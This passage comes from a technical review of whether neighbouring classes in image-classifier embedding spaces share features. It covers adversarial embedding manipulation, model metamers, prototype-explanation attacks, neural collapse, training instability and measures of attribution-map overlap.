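One way to look for such cases is to make them. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started with a source picture $I_s$ and a guide picture $I_g$, usually of something unrelated. They searched for a slightly altered source whose embedding was as close as possible to the guide's:

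$$I_\alpha = \arg\min_I \lVert \phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert I - I_s \rVert_\infty < \delta$$

Here $\phi_k(I)$ is the list of values at layer $k$. The constraint means that each colour value of each pixel must change by less than $\delta$. The researchers mostly used $\delta = 10$ on a scale of 0 to 255, which makes the change nearly invisible.

The test used 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures and Caffenet's last layer before the output. The network never gave the altered picture the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's label, although the search had not used labels. In one illustration, a picture that still looks like a car produces almost the same pattern of activity in the network as a photograph of a dog.

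In embedding space, the altered picture and its guide also had the same three nearest training pictures in 71% of pairs on Caffenet and in 72% to 91% of pairs on five other networks. Statistical checks of the surrounding points found nothing unusual about the new embeddings, so someone looking only at a map of embeddings would have no reason to suspect that the pictures had been altered.

Sabour and colleagues then repeated the search on versions of Caffenet with random weights. The table shows the average last-layer distance from the altered picture to the guide, as a fraction of the distance from the source to the guide.

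| Limit on pixel change ($\delta$) | Trained network | Random weights, orthonormal | Random weights, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

A random network has not learned to detect dogs or cars, so a match between two of its embeddings can't reflect learned features that the pictures share. The near-equal columns suggest that the network's architecture largely makes such matches possible. They also limit what the experiment can show about training, since the trained network's results are hardly any different.

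The altered picture approaches the guide's embedding gradually, layer by layer. In the first convolutional layer, 78% of the units active for either the altered picture or its source were active for both. The overlap fell to 60% in the third layer, 33% in the fifth and 12% in the last layer before the output. So the early layers still respond largely to the car, and the later ones respond as they do to the dog. If early-layer responses count as features, the altered picture and the guide have nearly the same embedding but different features. The percentages would be easier to interpret next to the overlap between two unrelated photographs.

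The method didn't always work on low-resolution pictures and hand-drawn characters. It also often failed in the last layer before the output when Caffenet was further trained on photographs sorted by style.

### Model metamers

Sabour and colleagues required the altered picture to keep looking like the source, but Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) dropped that requirement in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a chosen stage of a network responded to it almost exactly as it did to a particular photograph. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different colours that look identical to people. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and if, on three separate measures, the responses to the two matched far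 better than responses to random pairs of pictures.

People then sorted the photographs and metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The experiments covered ten networks, five of them trained on larger datasets. For all ten, people easily recognised metamers matched at early stages, but their accuracy fell for those matched at later stages and was close to chance for the last stages. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. Four networks trained without labels gave similar results.

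A metamer matches the photograph at the chosen stage and at every stage after it, but generally not at earlier stages. CAM and Grad-CAM use only the feature maps and what the network computes from them, so a metamer that matches the photograph at the last feature maps, before pooling, has the same heat map for every class. The map could mark where the dog's head is in the photograph, although a person would see only noise there in the metamer. If the metamer matches only after pooling, the two heat maps can mark different places.

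When Feather and colleagues showed these metamers from a standard ResNet-50 to 28 other networks, those networks generally couldn't recognise the ones from late stages either. Across 219 stages of the networks they studied, other networks tended to recognise the same metamers that people did. They conclude that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. Two pictures could therefore be close in one network's embedding space and far apart in another's, even if both networks classify photographs well.

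### Explanations that depend on closeness

For some classifiers, closeness in embedding space is the explanation. ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares the local feature at each cell with a set of learned prototypes, ten for each class in the usual setup. The score for a cell $z$ and a prototype $p$ rises as the distance between them shrinks:

$$s(z,p) = \log\left(\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert_2 + 1}{\lVert z-p\rVert_2 + \epsilon}\right)$$

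Here $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. The network takes each prototype's highest score anywhere in the picture and adds these scores using class weights. Near the end of training, it replaces each prototype with the nearest local feature from a training picture of the same class, so every prototype has a patch that one can display. The explanation for a new picture has the form "this part looks like that part".

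Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, point out that a "this looks like that" explanation works only if two image patches look similar to a person exactly when the network gives them similar local features. They tested both directions on CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species.

In the first test, they took a correctly classified bird and a prototype that matched a sensible part of it, such as a head prototype that matched the head. They then added noise to the relevant patches, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, to make the prototype match somewhere else. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. The classifier still identified the species correctly in every noisy picture they used, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed that the explanation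 had changed.

To measure how often this works, they took 200 pictures and tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes in each one, counting a picture as a success if at least one prototype moved. They succeeded in 99.5% of pictures with one version of the network and 93.0% with another. The success rate for a single prototype could be considerably lower.

The second test used JPEG compression rather than a deliberate attack on a picture. The researchers chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training pictures as low-quality JPEGs, which leaves faint artefacts. They trained ProtoPNets on the mix of compressed and uncompressed pictures, then compared compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test pictures. The two versions look almost the same to a person, but without the artefacts, the scores of the best-matching prototypes fell sharply and other prototypes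 often ranked highest instead.

The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, for the three networks on which Hoffmann and colleagues built ProtoPNets. The last column is for networks they trained with random compression across all species.

| Network | Ordinary training, original pictures | Half the species compressed, same compression in the test | Half the species compressed, original test pictures | Random compression, original pictures |
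|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75 | 80.19 | 44.75 | 76.32 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58 | 82.14 | 46.12 | 77.70 |
| VGG-19 | 76.39 | 81.08 | 49.60 | 76.30 |

The compression artefacts made the task easier, presumably because they showed which half of the species a bird belonged to. Removing them lowered accuracy by 31 to 36 points. The pictures of the other 100 species are identical in both test sets, so the whole drop comes from the compressed half. If the halves are about equal in size, accuracy on that half fell by roughly 63 to 72 points.

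The JPEG test is the more informative of the two about shared features. A large part of the high score for the two bird heads depended on compression artefacts that both patches contained. The explanation identified the right region, but a person looking at it would naturally conclude that the heads' shape or colour had produced the score. The palm plants in the wildlife study's porcupine pictures raise the same worry.

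### Neighbours among ordinary photographs

*PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for describing the kinds of picture on which a classifier fails. It also tests, on unaltered photographs, whether groups of neighbours in embedding space have much in common that can be put into words. The test used a CLIP model and two collections with detailed tags. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces and has 40 possible tags, while CUB-200 has 312.

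The first analysis looked at pairs of pictures that share many tags. The last column below gives the chance that such a pair is farther apart than a random pair.

| Collection | Shared tags, at least | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Chance of being farther apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0 | 9.49 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| CelebA | 5 | 8.89 | 1.21 | 0.34 |
| CelebA | 7 | 8.32 | 1.80 | 0.25 |
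| CUB-200 | 0 | 7.37 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| CUB-200 | 15 | 6.29 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| CUB-200 | 24 | 3.42 | 3.18 | 0.12 |

Rezaei and colleagues emphasise that pictures with many shared tags can still be far apart. But the table also shows a clear tendency for distance to fall as the number of shared tags rises, and the fall appears largest for birds with at least 24 tags in common. The standard deviation in that last row is oddly large, nearly equal to the mean, possibly because the sample included pictures paired with themselves, at distance zero. If 45% of the pairs were at zero and the rest averaged 6.2, the mean and standard deviation would be close to the reported values. The real fall in distance would then be from about 7.4 to 6.2, much smaller than the table suggests.

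Their second test checked how many tags pictures share when they are close in embedding space. They picked a picture at random, found its 50 nearest neighbours and counted the tags that at least 70% of those neighbours had. The average was 3.56 tags for faces and 2.53 for birds. For comparison, they looked for the largest set of tags that the picture shared with at least 50 others anywhere in embedding space. These sets averaged 7.55 tags for faces and 12.34 for birds.

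The gap looks large partly because the researchers chose the second set of groups for their shared tags. That makes the second number a maximum, and almost any embedding would score lower. A better comparison would be with 50 pictures chosen at random, which would also share a few tags if most faces in the collection have them. The test does show that 50 neighbours can have only two or three of the 312 listed properties largely in common. A person who named a cluster after a long list of shared traits would often be wrong about many of its members.

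The tags also record what people noted about the pictures, not what CLIP responds to. Two neighbours with few common tags could still share a feature that no tag covers, such as the lighting or camera angle, and a tag that two pictures share could have no influence on the embedding.

### Whether crafted pictures matter

A natural objection to using the altered pictures and the metamers as evidence is that no camera would take them. Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pictures, and most of the 150,491 directions above lead away from that part. A network could map many strange pictures to the same embedding and still keep photographs with different features far apart.

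This reply correctly rules out using crafted pictures to estimate how often ordinary neighbours differ in their features. An attack success rate of 99.5% doesn't mean that 99.5% of explanations are wrong, or even 1%. Hoffmann and colleagues say that the result with crafted noise is not very surprising, and they consider the JPEG result more relevant to practice. But the reply doesn't save the stronger claim that closeness is enough to establish shared evidence, because even an artificial counterexample refutes that claim. Inferring shared features from closeness therefore requires evidence that the two go together in ordinary pictures.

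The same reply partly applies to the JPEG experiment, because the researchers chose which species to compress and few datasets would divide so neatly. But datasets often combine pictures from several sources, and if the sources differ in both their cameras and the classes they supply, the network can learn to use the camera as a sign of the class. Hoffmann and colleagues are especially concerned about medical images, because a doctor would find it harder to notice an implausible match in them than most people do when a bird's head is matched to a stomach.

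Some evidence also comes from unaltered photographs. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers on ProtoPNet and its successors, reproduces a case from a study by Kim and colleagues in which a related model, ProtoTree, classified an ordinary photograph of a bird. ProtoTree gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to matches with prototypes that a person may not find similar. The review reports that Kim and colleagues also measured the gap between people's judgements and the models', and found a clear mismatch. It describes the problem as unresolved. A single score also doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture produced it.

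### Whether better training closes the gap

A second reply is that the results are real but reflect faults of particular networks. The usual remedy for crafted noise is adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures that already contain such noise. Hoffmann and colleagues tried it on their two ResNet versions, and it weakened the attack without stopping it. The share of pictures in which they could move a prototype fell from 99.5% to 34.0% for one version and from 93.0% to 27.0% for the other. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, a large drop of about 20 points in each case.

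The remedy for compression reduced accuracy far less. Each training picture had an even chance of being compressed, whatever its species, so the artefacts no longer identified the class. Prototype scores became much steadier, though not completely steady. As the earlier table shows, accuracy on the original pictures was within two points of ordinary training for all three networks. But researchers can use this remedy only if they know which irrelevant cue to randomise, such as compression or palm plants.

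Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training also made metamers easier to recognise for every vision network they tested it on. Training with random noise of the same size did not help in the same way. Other networks also recognised these metamers better, which suggests that adversarial training had removed some of each network's peculiarities. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs, and more robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance to attack and metamer recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant.

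Designers of prototype models have tried to tackle the mismatch directly. Elhadri and colleagues list several attempts:

- PIP-Net adds a training objective that encourages prototypes to match people's sense of similarity, but it doesn't say what a prototype stands for.
- LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture, so a person can see whether colour contributed to a match. It doesn't separate shape from texture.
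- ProtoFlow uses an invertible mapping to connect similarity in embedding space more closely with similarity between pictures.
- Another method compares the prototype's match in the full picture with its match when only the relevant part is visible, and penalises differences during training.

These designs make closeness a better guide to shared features, but only in the networks that use them. Most claims about neighbouring classes concern ordinary classifiers or CLIP models, which don't. The designs also address only some of the ways that images containing different evidence can end up close together. Adversarial training makes it harder to move an embedding with a small change to the picture, but it doesn't guarantee that pictures as different as a deckchair and a horse will be far apart. A network that averages over its grid will also give nearly the same embedding to a wheel in one corner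 and the same wheel in the opposite corner, however the network was trained.

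## What sets the distances between classes

The distance between two classes is evidence about their features only if those features helped set it. Training sets the distances, and parts of training unrelated to features such as wings or wheels can move two classes closer together or farther apart. In one extreme case, training makes all the distances equal.

### When all classes are equally far apart

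Papyan, Han and Donoho named this extreme case neural collapse in 2020. It appears when researchers keep training a classifier after it labels the training pictures correctly. The embeddings of each class's training pictures converge towards a single point, the class centroid. The centroids, measured from their common average, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another. Each class vector also comes to point in the same direction as its centroid.

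The final angle depends only on the number of classes, $C$. Write $u_c$ for the centroid of class $c$, measured from the common average and scaled to length one. These vectors sum to zero, so if every pair has the same cosine $q$,

$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_c u_c \Big\rVert^2 = C + C(C-1)\,q, \qquad q = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

The cosine is −0.111 with ten classes, an angle of about 96 degrees, and −0.001 with 1,000 classes, barely more than a right angle. The squared length of the vectors' sum can't be negative, so no arrangement could give every pair a lower cosine for the same number of classes.

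In a fully collapsed network, "cat" is as far from "dog" as it is from "airplane". The attribution maps for "cat" and "dog" could still agree more than those for "cat" and "airplane", but distance couldn't predict this because it is the same for every pair. In a nearly collapsed network, the distances would differ slightly, so one could rank the pairs, but the ranking might reflect little more than chance events in training.

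Pretrained networks usually stay well short of this point. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, note that developers often stop training early or train without labels, which leaves the pictures of a class well spread out. They measured this spread as a radius, the typical distance of a class's pictures from their centroid divided by the centroid's distance from the origin:

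$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu_k\rVert^2}}{\lVert \mu_k\rVert}$$

Under full collapse, every class would have a radius of zero. On ImageNet, class radii ranged from 0.4 to 4.3 in the largest network of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and from 0.6 to 2.7 in a CLIP model. The average radius in the DINOv3 network was 1.5, so images in a class typically lie farther from their centroid than the centroid lies from the origin.

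It is harder to tell from Avidan and colleagues' figures how unevenly the classes are spaced. Across the DINOv3 family, the average cosine between a class's centroid and its main rival's ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. These values are far above −0.001, but the researchers did not subtract the common average first, and any direction the classes share raises all the cosines. DINOv3 also learns without labels, so one wouldn't expect it to space the classes equally.

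The same study gives reason for caution about blaming errors on nearby centroids, as Miao and colleagues partly did for the reedbuck. Avidan and colleagues assigned each picture to the class whose centroid direction it matched best, which gave 85.5% accuracy with the largest DINOv3 network. When they randomly rotated the embeddings of each class around their centroid, leaving the centroids and the amount of spread unchanged, accuracy rose to 100%. A large rise is unsurprising, because a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions is nearly at a right angle to every centroid. Still, the distances between centroids can't have caused the errors on their own. The errors came from pictures whose embeddings deviated toward particular rival classes. The main rivals of "king crab" include "plate", and those of "flute" include the oboe and the bassoon, but also "stage", which doesn't look like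 a flute but often appears in the same photographs.

### Stretching an axis

Even where distances vary, a network's predictions don't fully determine them. The vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at a right angle, so their cosine is 0. If we triple the first axis, they become $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and their cosine is

$$\frac{3\cdot 3 + 1\cdot(-1)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.8$$

If we triple the first entry of every class vector, we can keep the class scores the same by dividing the first entry of every picture's embedding by three. Each score is a sum of products of matching entries, and the two changes cancel in the first product.

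| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Class vectors of $a$ and $b$ | $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ | $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ |
| Cosine between the class vectors | 0 | 0.8 |
| Centroids of $a$ and $b$ | $(3, 3)$ and $(3, -3)$ | $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ |
| Cosine between the centroids | 0 | −0.8 |
| Scores of $a$'s centroid for $a$ and $b$ | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 |

The class vectors are now closer together by cosine and the centroids are farther apart, although every prediction is the same. Class activation maps add up the same products, so the maps for $a$ and $b$ agree exactly as much as before. Any relation between cosine and attribution similarity therefore depends partly on how the axes are scaled. Euclidean distance also depends on scaling. Tripling the second axis instead would have increased the distance between the class vectors from 2 to 6.

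Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that training can leave the scale of the embedding axes undetermined. Their proof covers linear matrix factorisation, a method that recommender systems use to predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned embeddings. One common training objective penalises only the product of the two embedding matrices, so every rescaling of the axes is an equally good solution. If the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, and found that three reasonable choices of scale gave very different similarities between items.

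This doesn't apply to every linear model. When the objective penalises the two sets of embeddings separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity. They expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems but don't prove it.

Part of the argument carries over to deep classifiers. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, build on a known theorem about networks that score classes by a dot product and apply a softmax. If two such networks give identical probabilities for every picture, and their embeddings and class vectors use all the available dimensions, then one network's embeddings are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Stretching an axis is one such transformation,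 and it can change cosines, so identical predictions can come with many different sets of cosines.

The training procedure then determines which set a network ends up with. Many classifiers use weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It resembles the objective with separate penalties and should narrow the range of possible sets. CLIP largely avoids the problem because it scores pictures by cosine similarity, so stretching an axis would change its predictions.

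### Easy features take up more of the embedding

How strongly a feature affects the embedding depends partly on how easy it was to learn. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to predict two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The two features were statistically independent and each had its own output, so they were equally important to the task. By the end of training, the networks predicted both perfectly on new inputs.

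The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last layer before the output each feature explained. The easy feature explained far more. When they plotted the two main directions of variation, the embeddings formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature made almost no visible difference. The easy feature's share also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

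The order of learning explains only part of the gap. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways and may represent its parts separately. The gap disappeared when the researchers both trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four inputs as part of the feature.

Suppose, for example, that the easy feature takes the values 3 and −3 in an embedding, the hard feature takes the values 1 and −1, and each combination is a class. The classes at $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ share the easy feature. They are 2 apart and have a cosine of 0.8. The classes at $(3, 1)$ and $(-3, 1)$ share the hard feature, but they are 6 apart and have a cosine of −0.8. A classifier needs both features to tell the four classes apart, but the distances mostly reflect the easy one. Closeness in this network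 is a sign of a shared feature, but classes that are far apart can share one too.

Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases across a range of networks, in experiments on images, language and lists of numbers. They also found that some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task shifted or even reversed the biases. So the features that dominate a particular network's distances may not be the easiest ones.

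### Retraining the same network

If chance has a large influence on the distances, retraining a network should change which classes are neighbours. Nielsen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ten times with different random seeds. They gave it embeddings of two numbers so they could plot them directly. "Automobile" and "truck" were neighbours in all ten networks, and so were "cat" and "dog". "Airplane" and "bird" were neighbours in only five, and in four of the other five, "frog" lay between them. "Truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one network and between "automobile" and "horse" in another, although the two networks performed almost equally well.

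The researchers suggest that pictures of some classes are so similar that placing them far apart would make the network less accurate, while other classes can go in several equally good places. They also prove that two networks can make nearly identical predictions without having similar embeddings. To show this, they take one network and shuffle the positions of its classes, moving each class's pictures together with its class vector. Each picture still lies closest to its own class. If the class vectors are long, the softmax gives almost all the probability to that class, so changing which class comes second hardly affects the predictions.

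In a simulation of this construction, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length of the class vectors increased from 3 to 18. The average correlation between the two networks' embeddings, after the best linear matching, never exceeded 0.001. A confident classifier can therefore reach almost the same training loss with quite different neighbours in embedding space.

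The experiment probably exaggerates how unstable ordinary networks are. In two dimensions, the classes have to spread out around the origin, so each has a neighbour on either side whether or not they have anything in common. If ten classes were arranged at random, any given pair would be adjacent 2 times out of 9. "Airplane" and "bird" were adjacent five times out of ten, which is somewhat more than chance would suggest, and "cat" and "dog" were adjacent all ten times, which is far more. Spacing ten classes equally takes at least nine dimensions. Most classifiers have that many, but these networks had only two. In a separate test on artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues also found that wider networks learned more similar embeddings from one seed to the next.

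### Comparing different ImageNet networks

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, computed the cosine distance between every pair of class vectors in each of ten pretrained ImageNet classifiers with embeddings of ordinary size (five transformers and five convolutional networks). They report that the same broad neighbourhoods recur across networks, but the order of the closest neighbours varies. In the average over all ten networks, "hen" is among birds, "holster" among weapons and "coral reef" among sea creatures.

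Plots for three of the networks illustrate the agreement, but readers have to compare them by eye. The distances were also standardised within each network before averaging, which keeps the pattern but hides how large the differences are. A nearly collapsed network could produce an equally detailed plot.

The networks' behavior is better evidence that these distances are meaningful. The researchers painted objects out of photographs and pasted in objects from other classes, some close to the original class and some distant. Recognition of the pasted object was on average 14.5 percentage points lower for the most distant classes than for the closest. Accuracy fell in all 35 networks they tested, including 21 from families that were not used to calculate the average distances.

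The agreement was weaker for networks that learned their features without labels. Bersch and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on the frozen features of three such networks and compared the resulting distances with the ten-network average. The rank correlations were 0.25 for DINOv1, 0.24 for DINOv2 and 0.56 for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The MAE figure is hard to interpret because its classifier was only 40.7% accurate. Recognition still fell as distance increased, whichever of the three networks the distances came from.

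The choice of points also mattered within a single network. For DINOv2, the researchers also measured distances between classes using each pair's most similar pictures instead of class vectors. As these distances grew, recognition dropped at first and then rose above its starting level, whereas it had fallen steadily with the class-vector distances. The neighbourhoods of CLIP's text embeddings also differed from those of the image classifiers.

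One of their control experiments suggests that scenery is probably part of what neighbouring classes share. When the researchers showed networks the backgrounds alone, six representative networks still named the missing object's class in 13.3% of pictures on average. Among the wrong answers of all 35 networks, about 25% were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing one, compared with 2.9% expected by chance. A linear readout explains part of this excess, because it gives classes with similar class vectors similar scores on any picture. But with the object gone, the evidence for those scores must have come from the scenery, unless the editing left traces of the object.

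The two stability studies agree more than they first appear to, since in both, some close relationships persist across networks and others change. The ImageNet classifiers are a stronger test because they have many more dimensions and different architectures. But they all learned to distinguish the same 1,000 classes, so any link between a class and its usual scenery in the training photographs could appear in all of them. A recurring neighbourhood may therefore still reflect a quirk of the dataset, even though it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

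### Changing the training objective

Deep metric learning trains distances directly, teaching the network to place pictures of the same class close together and pictures of different classes far apart. In *Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?*, Kobs, Steininger and colleagues (2021) compared 14 loss functions for this task. Ranking losses compare pictures with one another, while classification losses compare each picture with a learned point for its class. All the networks had the same architecture and started from the same ImageNet weights.

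For each picture, the researchers measured how strongly each pixel affected the distance between the embeddings of the picture and a black image. They then correlated these maps between networks. The last column compares the trained networks with the starting network, which had ImageNet weights and a random last layer.

| Dataset | Same type of loss | Ranking against classification | Trained against starting network |
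|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Online Products | 0.57–0.69 | 0.43–0.55 | 0.48–0.63 |
| Cars196 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.74–0.75 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

On cars and birds, changing the loss made almost no difference to which parts of an image the networks used. But for birds, the starting network's maps were nearly as similar to the trained networks' maps as those were to each other, so the shared ImageNet weights may explain most of the agreement. On the product photographs, the type of loss clearly mattered. These comparisons use the same picture in different networks, so they test whether features are stable across networks, not whether neighbouring classes share them.

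In a second experiment, Kobs and colleagues tested which properties brought pictures together. They rendered 100,000 images of six car models, choosing the colour, viewpoint and lighting independently. They gave these images to the networks trained on Cars196 and checked how often an image's neighbours had the same value of each property. Their scores measure how unlikely the result would be by chance, so the table shows them converted into shares of neighbours. The conversion assumes that the groups are equal in size and that the scores were calculated by dividing by the standard deviation. The article's printed formula divides by the variance instead, which couldn't produce scores as high as those reported.

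| Property | Expected by chance | Ranking losses | Classification losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car model | 16.7% | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| Car rotation | 12.5% | 24.1% | 23.7% |
| Camera height | 25.0% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Sun elevation | 33.3% | 35.5% | 35.6% |
| Car hue | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| Background hue | 10.0% | 10.5% | 10.7% |

Classification and ranking losses give nearly the same profile. Kobs and colleagues found statistically significant differences between them for most properties, with classification losses more sensitive to colour and ranking losses more sensitive to viewpoint. But with 100,000 images, even tiny differences can be statistically significant.

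The direction a car faces had nearly as large an effect as its model, relative to chance, although the networks had learned only to tell car models apart. If photographers tend to shoot two car models from the same angle, the two models' centroids could therefore be closer together even if the cars have little in common.

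## What overlap between attribution maps can show

Two classes can be close in embedding space because they look alike, share a background, or are things photographers tend to shoot from the same angle, but the distance doesn't show which reason applies. Attribution maps can narrow down the reason by marking where the evidence for each class lies in the image. The meaning of an overlap depends on which maps one compares and whether they reflect what the network does.

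### One photograph or two

The simplest design compares two maps of one photograph, one for each class, such as the maps for "impala" and "reedbuck" on a photograph of an impala. The cells of the two maps line up automatically, and an overlap suggests that the same parts of the picture raise both scores. But because the picture contains no reedbuck, the second map marks whatever in the impala counts towards "reedbuck", and the network may use something else to recognise an actual reedbuck. Also, if the two class vectors are nearly equal, the way the maps are calculated guarantees that they agree, so the overlap adds little to what the distance already showed.

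The other design draws each class's map on photographs of that class, which avoids these problems. But the same map cell may then cover a head in one photograph and grass in the other, so the photographs have to be matched.

One solution is to align the objects. In *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Halimi Milani, Nikho and colleagues (2025) worked with scans of a growth joint at the base of the skull. An expert had cropped and aligned the scans, so each cell covers roughly the same anatomy in every patient, and averaging the maps across patients makes sense.

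Photographs of wild animals are much harder to align, but part labels can replace alignment. If a dataset marks the head, wings and tail of every bird, one can add up the heat on each part and compare the totals for two species. This still compares regions, though, and comparing features requires concept labels, which name visual properties such as red spots or a striped pattern. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, develops methods for extracting such concepts from a network. In tests with users, Fel found that heat maps could expose biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones.

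### Measuring the overlap

Take two maps on a grid of two rows and three columns:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 3 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ hottest cells that the maps have in common. Writing $T_k(P)$ for the set of the $k$ hottest cells in $P$,

$$O_k(P,Q) = \frac{|T_k(P)\cap T_k(Q)|}{k}$$

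Intersection over union (IoU) first turns each map into a mask by keeping the cells above some threshold. It then divides the number of cells in both masks by the number in at least one:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(P,Q) = \frac{|B_P\cap B_Q|}{|B_P\cup B_Q|}$$

Halimi Milani and colleagues use each map's median as its threshold. Here both medians are 1.5, so each mask contains three cells. The masks share two cells and together cover four, which gives an IoU of 0.5.

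Pearson correlation uses all the values and measures whether the maps rise and fall together:

$$r(P,Q) = \frac{\sum_i (P_i-\bar P)(Q_i-\bar Q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (P_i-\bar P)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i (Q_i-\bar Q)^2}}$$

Both maps average 2. Subtracting 2 from each cell, multiplying the matching cells and adding the products gives $4+4+4-2-2+4 = 12$. Dividing by the denominator, 30, gives a correlation of 0.4. The top-1 overlap is 0 because the two maps have different highest-valued cells. The same two maps agree by half, moderately or not at all, depending on the measure.

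The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far apart the heat lies. It scales each map to a total of 1 and finds the cheapest way to turn one into the other by moving heat between cells:

$$W(P,Q) = \min_T \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, d(i,j)$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the amount of heat moved from cell $i$ to cell $j$, and $d(i,j)$ is the distance between them. The Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $Q$ is 0.5, because half of the heat has to move by one cell. If two maps each have a single hot cell, their IoU is 0 whether the hot cells are neighbours or in opposite corners, but the Wasserstein distance is much larger when they are in opposite corners. The formula that Halimi Milani and colleagues print under this name adds up weighted differences between matching cells. It isn't the usual Wasserstein distance, because it doesn't account for moving heat between cells.

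These numbers need a baseline. Two unrelated masks that each cover half the cells will on average share a quarter of the grid and together cover three quarters, for an IoU of about one third. The table applies this baseline to results from Halimi Milani and colleagues, who compared maps on the skull scans with the average map of a reference network trained on such scans. Some maps came from networks trained on the same kind of scan, and others from networks trained on X-rays for a different diagnosis.

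| Measure | Trained on other X-rays | Trained on skull scans | Expected from unrelated maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.32 | 0.46 | about 0.33 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.39 | 0.70 | above 0 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.02 | 0.40 | 0 |

The correlation shows that there was essentially no agreement between the maps, even though the IoU was 0.32 and the cosine was 0.39. Grad-CAM maps have no negative values after the final ReLU, so even unrelated maps tend to have a clearly positive cosine.

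### Neighbours by features and neighbours by attribution

One can also build the attribution map into the embedding and check whether each picture gets different neighbours. Xuan, Piazentin Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, do this in a tool for finding groups of pictures in which a classifier relies on the wrong cue. They scale a picture's Grad-CAM map so that its weights $W_p$ add up to 1, then use it to average the local features $A_p$:

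$$F_W = \sum_p W_p A_p$$

If every cell has the same weight, this is the ordinary pooled embedding. Otherwise, the hot cells count for more.

Suppose one picture has two cells with local features $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, and another has $(2,2)$ in both cells. Their ordinary embeddings are both $(2,2)$. For a class vector of $(1,0)$, all the heat in the first picture is on the first cell, so its weighted embedding is $(4,0)$. The heat in the second picture is even, so its weighted embedding stays at $(2,2)$. Weighting therefore separates two pictures that have the same ordinary embedding, but the weighted embedding still discards location.

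Xuan and colleagues compared the ordinary and attribution-weighted spaces using each picture's ten nearest neighbours. They measured the cosine similarity of the neighbours' ordinary embeddings and compared their maps with a similarity score based on the Wasserstein distance. In the attribution-weighted space, the averages were 0.90 for embeddings and 1.07 for maps. They report that neighbours in the ordinary space had about equally similar embeddings but much less similar maps. For three randomly chosen pictures, the heat maps of neighbours in the ordinary space did not look alike.

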